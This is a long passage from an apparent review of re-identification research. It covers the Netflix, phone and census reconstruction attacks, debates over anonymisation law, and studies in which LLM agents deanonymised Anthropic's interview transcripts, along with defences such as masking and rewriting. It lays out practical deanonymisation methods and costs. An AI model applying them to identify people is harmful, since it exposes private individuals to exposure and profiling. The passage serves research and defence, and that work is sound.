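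Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, identified Netflix subscribers from their film ratings. Some subscribers had also rated films under their real names on the Internet Movie Database, a public website. By comparing the two sets of ratings, the researchers found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed films those people had not discussed in public and, through them, their apparent political preferences. The technique tolerated changes to the data and some mistakes in what the attacker believed about the person.

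Re-identification succeeds because the records are long. Narayanan and Felten (2014) note in *No silver bullet* that the average subscriber had 213 dated ratings. Hardly anyone else will have watched the same 213 films, let alone on the same days. Someone who knew a little about a subscriber's taste, perhaps from a chat at work, had a better than 80% chance of finding that person's record.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found the same pattern in mobile phone data in 2013. They picked a few random points, each a place and a time, from one person's location history and counted how many other people's histories contained them all. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half. Making the places and times less precise did very little to prevent this. Narayanan and Felten add that two random points will often be a person's home and workplace, which friends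 already know and others can buy from data brokers.

A 2021 follow-up, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how the share of unique people falls as a dataset grows to one million people, and used the slope to set a lower bound for larger datasets. Even among 20 million people, four points would single out at least 73%, and five points at least 90%.

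In 2015 de Montjoye and colleagues studied credit card records. A card history is also a list of places and times, so the same method applies. An acquaintance who remembers a lunch, a haircut and a pair of shoes has three points to search with. As with the phone data, the researchers measured how few purchases it takes to leave only one matching record, but they did not find out whose record it was.

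### Incomplete files and larger populations

Organisations often release only a sample of their records, which gives them a reasonable defence against claims that people can be identified. If a file covers 1% of the population and one record in it matches your neighbour, the record may belong to someone else with the same details, and your neighbour may not be in the file.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested that defence. Their statistical model learns from a sample how attributes occur together, then estimates the probability that a particular combination belongs to only one person in the whole population. On 210 populations the model was good at telling unique people from the rest, scoring between 0.84 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It estimated that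 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Sampling therefore offers almost no protection against someone who knows all 15 correctly. Few strangers would, but an employer, an insurer or a data broker might.

In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, published six years later, the same three researchers (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) studied how quickly identification gets harder as the number of people grows. They measured correctness, the share of people an attacker would match to the right record. A person with unique details counts as 1, and someone whose details match two other people's counts as ⅓, because the attacker would have to guess. If four people out of ten are unique and the other six form two groups of three, correctness is (4 + 6 × ⅓) / 10, or 60%.

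Their model has two parameters. One is the amount of information in the details the attacker knows, and the other describes how unevenly people are distributed among the possible combinations. Researchers can estimate both from a small test and then project the result to a larger population. For example, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000. Forecasts for populations ten times the size of the test were typically off by about 5 percentage points for demographic details, 4 for sparse records such as shopping baskets, and 10 for machine-learning techniques.

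The forecasts differ widely between kinds of data. One face recognition system would pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among the world's 7.53 billion people. Recognising authors by their writing style worked in small groups, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, though that forecast is based on an older technique than the AI agents in the next section. A large population may therefore protect people whose records contain only weak clues, but an organisation has to show that its own data are of that kind. Rocher and colleagues also warn that a low average does not make a release anonymous. Even if only 5% of people would be identified correctly, some people are still identifiable, and nobody can tell from the average who they are.

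### How often attacks succeed

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, re-examined the Weld case and found that the voter list was incomplete. It covered only 55% of the roughly 99,000 people living in Cambridge at the time. Weld was the only registered man with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared both. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. With 150 men, it rises to 66%. Using the voter list alone, Sweeney would have had about a one in three chance of being wrong.

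News coverage made the match reliable. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, local stations repeatedly showed the footage, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have found his record from those reports without a voter list. An ordinary patient would have been much harder to find, because an attacker would not know that the patient was in the file. Barth-Jones adds that under today's Safe Harbor rules, Weld would share his visible details with 7,299 other men.

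Narayanan and Felten reply that Sweeney didn't need a complete list of residents, only Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, which were easy to find elsewhere. The medical details could settle any remaining doubt. I think both sides are right that the record was identifiable and that identifying it depended heavily on outside knowledge about Weld. They disagree about how many other patients have a neighbour, colleague or rival who knows as much about them.

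The sceptics' best evidence is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified someone. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, but the plausible range was wide, from 5% to 48%, because many of the datasets were tiny. Only two of the 14 were on data that met an existing standard for de-identification. Weld's record would have failed Safe Harbor, and so would the Netflix file, because it contained exact dates.

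The US health department commissioned one of those two attacks, which used health records. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 hospital records that complied with Safe Harbor, bought commercial data on the population, and looked for matches. The hospitals then checked the suspected matches against the real names. Two were correct, or 0.013% of the records.

That figure is very low, and it is the only one of its kind in the review. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. Attacks may go unpublished because they failed and are uninteresting, or because they succeeded and the attacker has something to hide. The review mentions an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. All four reviewers also had a stake in the answer because they did consulting work on de-identification,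 and *Correction* (2015), by El Emam and colleagues, adds that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics.

By 2014 the argument had become public. Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a paper arguing that commentators had exaggerated the research. ITIF's *Protecting Data Innovation and Privacy* (2014) describes their view that a new attack is a reason to improve the techniques, not to abandon them. They pointed out that the Netflix researchers had confidently identified only two of 480,189 subscribers.

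Much of the disagreement is about which denominator to use when calculating the share of people re-identified. El Emam's review records the Netflix attack as two people out of 50, presumably because the researchers had tried to find only a small group. In a later study, Sweeney used newspaper stories to look for 81 people in Washington State's hospital data and found 35 of them, or 43%. In *De-identification Protocols*, Cavoukian and El Emam (2014) prefer to divide by the roughly 600,000 records in the file, which gives 0.0058%. But Sweeney did not look for the other patients, so this figure mostly reflects how few people she looked for. The 43% applies only to people whose accidents make the news.

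Narayanan and Felten compare the Netflix result to a video of someone defeating a car's security system, where nobody would be reassured that the thief had opened only one car. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, object that a flaw in a lock is the same in every car, while the chance of re-identification varies from record to record. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it does not answer Narayanan and Felten's more practical point that a company can repair faulty software and cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. New York City had released records of about 173 million taxi trips with badly disguised driver and cab numbers, and once somebody had reversed the disguise, the city could do nothing about the copies.

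Both camps had tested the same dataset, from the Heritage Health Prize, which offered $3 million for predicting patients' health from insurance claims. El Emam's team prepared the data and put the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. Before the release, the organisers hired Narayanan to attack the data. He thought El Emam's team had done the job as well as anyone could, but his own estimate was up to 12.5%, about fifteen times as high.

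The difference came from assumptions about the attacker. El Emam's team assumed that the attacker would not know the order of a patient's illnesses, which Narayanan found baffling. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit and seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. A quarter of the patients had that many codes, and about half of those patients were unique. El Emam and Arbuckle called this assumption unrealistic, since most patients don't know their own codes, and noted that Narayanan had not identified a single person. Both estimates depend on a forecast of what a stranger would know, not on the data alone, and the law requires organisations to make this kind of forecast.

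### Unique in the file, and named

Several of these disputes come from treating three different findings as one. Barth-Jones (2015), in *How Anonymous Is Anonymity?*, distinguishes being unique in a sample, being unique in the population, and being re-identifiable. A woman may be the only 63-year-old in a file of hospital patients even though forty other 63-year-olds live in her town. If she is the only 63-year-old in the town, a match must be her, but an attacker still needs a source that connects her age to her name.

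The phone and card studies establish the first of these. In the EDPB's terms, such data fail No Record Isolation, but that alone does not make them personal. The Netflix study went further and showed that a public website provided the missing connection for some subscribers, which is a failure of No Linkage. Researchers put names to the Weld record and to records in the Washington hospital data by using newspapers and public registers, which are plainly means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

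Under European law, a person can be identifiable without being named. If a company buys phone records to send offers to particular phones, a unique history is therefore most of what it needs to identify someone in the legal sense. This makes the sceptics' objection that nobody in the phone study was re-identified weaker in Europe than in the United States.

The health department's experiment is good but limited evidence for the other side. It shows that one skilled team with a commercial database could identify almost nobody in a Safe Harbor file. It does not cover an attacker who already knows a patient's medical history, and Safe Harbor leaves in diagnoses and the year of a visit, the details Narayanan's 12.5% relied on. It is also unclear how a European regulator should judge the result, because the risk to most people in the file was negligible but two of the 15,000 patients were identifiable.

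Newer work has added few trials of this kind. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, from April 2026, proposes rating the re-identification risk of medical files by searching the literature up to November 2024 for attacks, preferably verified ones. Another approach is to stop releasing copies and have researchers work inside a secure system that prevents them from bringing in other datasets. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, found no published method of re-identifying patients under those conditions.

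That protects patients better than a promise in a contract, but it also limits who can check whether the records are anonymous. Sweeney could test the Massachusetts file because she could obtain it.

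## Interview transcripts re-identified by AI agents

Hospital files and film ratings come as tables, so a computer can compare them field by field. Interviews and doctors' letters have no fields, so identifying the person described used to take someone with time and some knowledge of the subject. AI agents, which are language models that search the web and decide what to look up next, can now do much of that work.

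In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI. Its model Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs through platforms for paid online tasks (Anthropic, 2025). All of them agreed that the company could release their transcripts, and Anthropic redacted some details before publishing them.

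Claude asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. Even an answer without names can be specific enough to match a single published paper.

### Three attempts on the same transcripts

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first attempt in January. A model picked out the 24 scientists who had mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for publications that matched their projects. It reported high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some of the matched publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to them. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

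In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used an AI agent to try to identify 33 scientists from transcripts of interviews about their past research (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). The agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts in October. A first pass gave confident answers for 124, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's own dataset, which the agent had found online, and three to businesses. The researchers repeated the search and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. Forty-three matches met this standard.

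| Study | Interviewees tested | Identified | Share of those tested | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 |

The first two rates apply to scientists who described past work in some detail. The third covers everyone, including, for example, a freelance 3D character artist whose account of their job would fit many other people. Only three of the 43 matches came from the creative group. Wen and Li also used a stricter rule for accepting a match and ran most of their searches on a small model.

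None of the researchers had a list of the interviewees' real names, so all three counts are estimates. Repeating a search removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake in all four runs.

Under the EDPB's rule on mixed datasets, a few identifiable scientists can make the whole file count as personal data, whether the choice of denominator puts the re-identification rate at 3% or 25%.

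Anthropic does not rely on the transcripts being anonymous. Li wrote to the company the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down and ask the participants for consent again. It replied that they had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and knew to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description and, as of 8 January, had done nothing further. A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News that the company had not attributed any response to an individual (*Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, 2026).

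That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic published without permission, but a weaker one to Li's other point, that participants may not have understood the risk. According to the script for the general workforce, nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed to you", which they could easily have taken to mean that nobody would find out who they were. Some scientists admitted doubts about their own skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

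### How accurate the attacks are

To measure how often an attack succeeds, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and asked an AI agent to identify the person. The agent gave the right name for 226 users and a wrong one for 25, and it named nobody for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

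Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. An attacker who answers only when very sure gets higher precision but lower recall.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised the accounts, a similarity search shortlisted 100 for each profile, and other models chose a match and rated their confidence in it. At 99% precision, the system correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. When the researchers adapted the Netflix study's method to compare lists of employers, cities and programming languages, it matched 0.1%.

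The older method was designed for film ratings, so it is not best suited to biographies. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tried to connect Reddit users' posts in one film forum with the same users' posts in others. At 99% precision, the new method matched 2.8% of users and the older one matched none. Users who had mentioned more films in both places were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the new method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

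Most people would be harder to find than the Hacker News users, who had published their own identities and probably took little care to hide them. Every LinkedIn profile in the larger test also had a matching account in the pool. Outside a test, many targets have no match, and the tool may name the wrong person for any of them. Suppose a tool finds 45% of the people who can be found and wrongly names 1% of those who cannot. If only 100 of its 10,000 targets can be found, it produces 45 right names and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 31%. An attacker can raise precision by accepting only matches that are more certain. Lermen and colleagues estimated from another Reddit test that an attacker could still find about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

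Wen and Li built a benchmark, AgentDoxx, to test attacks and defences on text whose subjects they knew. It contains 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model wrote the interviews from facts on those pages, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell a sample of the interviews from Anthropic's real transcripts.

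Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Turning off web search reduced the risk, but three models that anyone can download still recognised 15% to 28% of the subjects from their training alone. When the researchers counted only confident answers, average recall was highest for professors (51%) and lowest for actors (6%). Because everyone in the benchmark had a public web presence, Wen and Li warn against treating these rates as estimates for the general population.

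### Masking names and rewriting text

Wen and Li then took 143 of the interviews that at least one set-up had solved, and tried several defences against 12 set-ups.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages flagged by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
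| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leave the text alone and tell the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names is the usual practice for large text releases, but it gave little protection here. At least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of the masked interviews. People are often identified by an ordinary phrase that combines a role, a project and a period of time, and software that looks for names doesn't remove it.

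False details worked better, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept the right answer. False details also make the text less accurate and may lead an attacker to someone who has nothing to do with the interview.

The privacy instruction worked best on average, but its effect was the least reliable. Two set-ups never gave a correct name under it, while another identified slightly more people than it had without the instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results, and in 58% its answer still described the person's distinguishing details. The instruction also does not protect against an attacker who downloads a model and writes the instructions himself.

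Rewriting can work better if it starts from what an attacker would look for. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of Anthropic's real transcripts, chosen because an agent could identify the interviewee or a small group, such as a paper's authors. In its method, AURA, a model with web search first works out which details could lead to the person. Other models then rewrite only the risky passages, check several versions for leaks and lost content, and choose one.

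After name masking, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. After the main version of AURA, they identified between zero and seven, and the text kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers had marked as useful for analysis. Randomly changing the wording, at the strongest setting, stopped every attack but removed all of that information. AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model might identify some that these three missed.

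The best case for replacing names comes from German hospital letters. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection programs over 400 discharge letters and replaced anything that at least one program flagged as an identifier, except dates. Together, the programs missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. The researchers then tried to link each patient's letters through the words around the replaced names. A simple method never ranked the right patient first, and a trained method did no better than guessing. In a plain-language account of the work, Maier (2026) concludes that pseudonymising clinical text with enough detectors "has become very safe".

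The letters alone can't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers had themselves inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, and more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter. Even on the unmodified text, the trained attack succeeded 2.73% of the time. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures "describe the corpus more than the protection".

Their results on 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron are more informative. The simple attack ranked the right person first for 72% of queries before replacement and 0.93% afterwards. Training raised the success rate after replacement to 3.94%. Requiring two detectors to agree before replacing anything increased the number of names left in the emails from 152 to 1,816, and raised the simple attack's success rate to 5.09%. Using many detectors is therefore worthwhile, although it also changed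 about 38% of the emails' other words.

Maier and colleagues did not test an agent that could search the web, although such an agent had re-identified interviewees whose names were masked. It might well do worse on hospital letters, because few patients write publicly about their admissions, whereas scientists publish their projects. A relative or an employer could still recognise a patient from the illness and the dates.

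### What falling cost does to the legal test

Under the European test, it is now hard to argue that using free text to identify people who have a public record takes disproportionate effort. A single pass over all 1,250 transcripts at Li's price would cost at most $625, or about $15 for each of the 43 matches.

Cost also affects who is worth identifying. The EDPB wants organisations to weigh the value of a re-identified record against the effort of obtaining it. Few people would be worth hours of an investigator's time, but if identifying someone costs less than a dollar, a colleague may do it out of curiosity.

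This cheap search failed on more than 1,200 of the interviews, so it did not make everyone identifiable. The EDPB also expects a technique to give answers precise and reliable enough to distinguish the person. Most of the agents' guesses in AgentDoxx would fail that standard, since even the six strongest set-ups with web search were right only 18% to 45% of the time. But the models rated their confidence in each answer, and 89% to 97% of the answers they rated highly were correct. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses with almost no effort.

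Because effort is no longer much of an obstacle, the assessment depends mainly on whether a matching description of the person exists somewhere the attacker can search. The organisation that releases the text has little control over that. In the seventh of Li's confident cases, the scientist's main project was probably still under review, so the agent found only earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors. Once the project's paper is published, the same search could identify the scientist from the same transcript.

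## Rebuilding the 2010 US census from its published tables

Statistical tables describe groups, whereas the hospital records, film histories and interviews in the last two sections each described one person. Statistical agencies long assumed that combining people's data in this way provided much of the protection they needed. The US Census Bureau tested that assumption on its 2010 census by trying to work out the individual records from the published tables, which statisticians call reconstruction.

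### How the Bureau protected the census

In 2010 the Census Bureau counted 308,745,538 people in about 6.2 million inhabited blocks. A block is the smallest area for which it publishes figures, and some blocks have only one resident. Federal law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that would let someone identify an individual's answers.

Agencies use the term "disclosure control" for their methods of meeting such a duty. In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It chose a sample of households, paired each with a similar household nearby (one with the same number of adults and children, for example), and exchanged the two households' locations in the file. Each block kept its true number of residents and of adults, but some of its records now described people who lived elsewhere. The Bureau told users that swapping meant they should not assume a count of one or two in a table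 revealed anything about a particular person.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the two sets of rules under which the Bureau then published the swapped file. The Bureau gave researchers individual records for only a 10% sample of the population and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables covered everyone and included figures for single blocks, with no minimum population. In total the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics.

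Such different rules made sense only if nobody could turn the tables back into records. When the Bureau's data committee approved the 2010 releases, it acknowledged that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real" (Abowd and Hawes, 2022, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*). It deferred the matter to the planning of the next census.

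### How several tables add up to a record

Suppose an agency reports that the three males in a block have a median age of 30 and a mean age of 36. Their ages must add up to 3 × 36 = 108. The median is the middle age, so one of them is 30 and the other two ages add up to 78. The youngest can be any age from 0 to 30, and each choice fixes the age of the oldest, so there are 31 solutions. Further tables can rule some of them out.

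| What the agency has published | Possible ages of the youngest and oldest | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Median age 30, mean age 36 | From 0 and 78 to 30 and 48 | 31 |
| Also: one male is under 18 | From 0 and 78 to 17 and 61 | 18 |
| Also: one male is aged 65 to 69 | From 9 and 69 to 13 and 65 | 5 |
| Also: one boy is aged 10 | 10 and 68 | 1 |

No table gives the oldest man's age as 68, but anyone who has all of them can work it out.

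In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that reconstruction can work on large datasets even if every statistic contains a small error. Suppose n people each answer a yes-or-no question, and an attacker can learn roughly how many in any chosen group said yes. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover almost all the answers with a manageable number of queries, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) explain in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so a good share of the published counts would have to be wrong by about 1,000 to prevent reconstruction. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the theorem the "death knell" for detailed public tables as agencies had traditionally prepared them.

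Under the theorem, the attacker chooses the questions, whereas a census office decides which tables to publish. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, identifies only one documented case in which this kind of attack worked on real statistics that the attacker had not chosen, and that was the Bureau's own experiment.

### The experiment

Abowd and his co-authors, all current or former Bureau employees or contractors, tried to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) of every person in the census. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, containing about 5 billion of the 150 billion statistics.

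The unknowns in each block are the numbers of people with each combination of characteristics. Each unknown must be zero or a positive whole number, and every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns. Commercial optimisation software can search for a set of records that satisfies all these equations.

Abowd and colleagues work through a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows three women aged 55 to 59, another shows 12 Black and four White residents, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Tables of age by race show that one of the three women is White and two are Black, and that the only White man is aged 67 to 69. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables the software used. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives on the block, and knows his name, can look up the race and ethnicity in his census record.

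Two of the tables gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands on every block. The bands are single years up to 21 and mostly two to five years wide after that. An attacker therefore always gets sex and age band right, and is uncertain only about the exact year of age within a band and about race and ethnicity, which have 126 possible combinations.

The attacker runs a second calculation to find out whether a solution is the only one. The software looks for two sets of records that both reproduce every table but differ as much as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, only one set fits, and it must match the file the Bureau used to make the tables. This check uses only public data.

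The tables allowed only one solution for 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks tend to be small, so their 97 million residents made up only about 31% of the population. Nationwide, any two solutions could differ on at most 20.1% of records. Abowd and colleagues had earlier obtained unique solutions for 82.9 million people without using two of the tables on race, so adding those two tables exposed another 14.3 million. The Census Bureau had published well over a hundred further sets of tables that an attacker could add.

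Abowd and colleagues use "perfectly reconstructed" to mean a match with the file after swapping, with ages grouped into bands. Compared with people's actual census answers, the rebuilt records for the whole country were right 91.9% of the time by age band but only 46.6% of the time by exact age.

### Putting names to the records

The rebuilt records had no names, but an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages can link it to the records by block, sex and age, and so learn each person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues tried this with two lists. The first combined files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial data companies around 2010. This list was poor, with only 37% of its usable entries agreeing with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The second used the census's own names, blocks, sexes and ages, to imitate an attacker with excellent information.

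A correct guess about someone's race may only reflect what is known about their group. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in 2020, so anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right. Abowd and colleagues therefore needed a comparison like the EDPB's, between what can be inferred with and without each person's record.

Removing each of 300 million people in turn and repeating the whole census would have taken far too much computing, so two methods of guessing served as a substitute. The first assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block. The second guesses in proportion to the block's mix. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, the first method is right about the nine White residents and always wrong about the Asian resident.

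A person was most exposed if they differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and the block had only one solution. The table gives the share of correct answers for the whole population and for this group.

| People and list of names | Most common on the block | Guess in proportion | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 45.9% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
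| Everyone, accurate list | 76.6% | 66.3% | 77.9% |
| Most exposed, commercial list | 3.3% | 20.9% | 95.4% |
| Most exposed, accurate list | 2.5% | 20.2% | 95.2% |

Across the whole population, the reconstruction did no better than a guess anyone could make from one table. But it was right about 19 times in 20 for people who stood out, whom such guesses nearly always got wrong.

The abstract applies this accuracy to all 3.4 million people in the group, which slightly overstates the result. The accurate list produced matches for only 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those matches were correct. The unmatched people had no counterpart in the rebuilt file, presumably because swapping had moved them to another block. The commercial list, which an outsider could have bought, produced 560,000 correct answers.

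A looser definition covers about 24 million people who lived on blocks of fewer than 100 residents and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. The reconstruction was right about them more than half the time, and was at least 32.6 percentage points more accurate than the proportional guess.

### The argument about chance

The best-known criticism came before these results. In 2021 Alabama, supported by 16 other states, sued over the Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census by adding random noise. Abowd defended the plan in court with an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. Linking them to commercial data correctly identified about 17% of the population. *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post on the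 dispute, reports that this figure rose to 58% with the best possible list of names, and that Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches would occur by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national population, then looked for random combinations of age and sex and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Random guesses of age and sex, combined with this rule, would therefore match on all four characteristics 40.9% of the time (52.6% × 77.8%), not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

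They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high on large blocks as on small ones. Reconstruction should work best on small blocks, where fewer solutions fit the published tables. But chance matches become more common as blocks grow, because a larger block is more likely to include, for example, a 43-year-old woman.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation overcounts matches. In their own procedure, each real person can match only one rebuilt record. If a block has one woman of 43 and a random generator produces three, the Bureau would count one match, but the simulation's method would count all three. This technical point is fair, but reconstruction still did little better than guessing nationally. In the later experiment, with the accurate list, reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 208.5 million people, while guessing each block's majority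 gave the right answer for 205.1 million. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the overall match rates reported in court could not show a breach of confidentiality. Paul Francis made a similar argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, adding that the Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority race, so guessing it is not an attack.

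Their argument is much weaker on small blocks. Where fewer than ten people lived, the Bureau's early experiment matched just over 20% of records on all four characteristics, while random draws matched age and sex alone only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper explain the 20% by noting that one of the main tables gives ages in five-year bands, so a guess at the exact year will be right about one time in five. But they also write that anyone can rearrange this table into individual records, with age band, sex and race, at "near-perfect accuracy". They thereby concede most of what the Bureau needed to show, because an age band is often enough to pick out one person on a small block.

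The later results show that chance cannot explain the success rate among people who differ from their neighbours. That rate was 95%, while the two kinds of guesswork reach about 3% and 20% in the same group.

### Whether a rebuilt record identifies anyone

Another objection, made by Muralidhar (2022) in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, is that a "practically infinite" number of reconstructions fit the tables, that each would attach different identities to the records, and that the Bureau had simply picked one. The Bureau replied in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that Muralidhar had studied an unrepresentative block and used the wrong version of the census categories.

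The better answer is to calculate how much two solutions can differ, because even a large number of solutions may be nearly identical. Suppose that a block of 1,000 people contains 20 pairs who could swap races without altering any table. That gives 2^20 solutions, more than a million, but they all agree about at least 960 residents. When ages are grouped into bands, there is provably only one solution for 97 million people, so Muralidhar's objection fails for them. It still partly holds for the remaining 211 million, since an attacker may not know which of their records are uncertain. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) still argues that many databases may fit the same statistics, which is true in general but not for most inhabited blocks in the 2010 census.

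Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer make the more basic objection that rebuilding a record is different from identifying a person. They imagine a block with ten White, non-Hispanic men, all aged 44. An attacker with a list of their names would assign the correct race and ethnicity to all ten and could claim complete success, but nothing connects a particular record to a particular man. If the records also gave each man's relationship to the head of his household, and all ten were different, the attacker would have a one in ten chance of matching a given name to the right relationship. They argue that real identification is possible only where a table contains a count of one.

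This is a sound criticism of the early figures, which included many people like these ten men. But the most exposed group in the later paper includes only people who were the sole member of their sex and age band on their block. The 68-year-old in Alabama is the only man in his age band on his block, so his name can go with only one record. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer had also complained that the Bureau gave no bounds on the accuracy of its reconstruction, and the later paper provides them.

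An attacker can indeed only rebuild the swapped file. If the Bureau had swapped enough households, a perfect reconstruction would have revealed little about anyone. But 96.4% of the records in the swapped file still agreed with people's real answers. Swapping protected people better on the smallest blocks, where 74% agreed, but it made only about one answer in 20 wrong among the most exposed people whom the attacker could match.

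They also argue that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than its choice of disclosure control, and the experiment supports this. Without tables for single blocks, far fewer people would have been alone in their sex and age band, and the equations would have had many more solutions.

Critics also doubt that anyone would bother to rebuild the census records. The census asks few questions, and Ruggles and Van Riper note that much of the information is available from voter registers and property records. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal the answers of an identified person. Abowd and colleagues respond that malicious users do not publicise what they do, that commercial files often lack data on children, and that they chose race only as an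 illustration. They say other tables might show whether somebody has a same-sex spouse or an adopted child, or houses more people than their lease allows. That is plausible, but they did not try to rebuild any of those facts, so their success rates may not apply to them.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the second half of the experiment. Anyone can download the tables and code and repeat the reconstruction, including the proof that a solution is unique, but only the Bureau has the real answers needed to confirm the 95%. Until the Bureau published that figure, an attacker would have been certain of what the swapped file contained but not of how often swapping had made it wrong.

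### Ranking the rebuilt records

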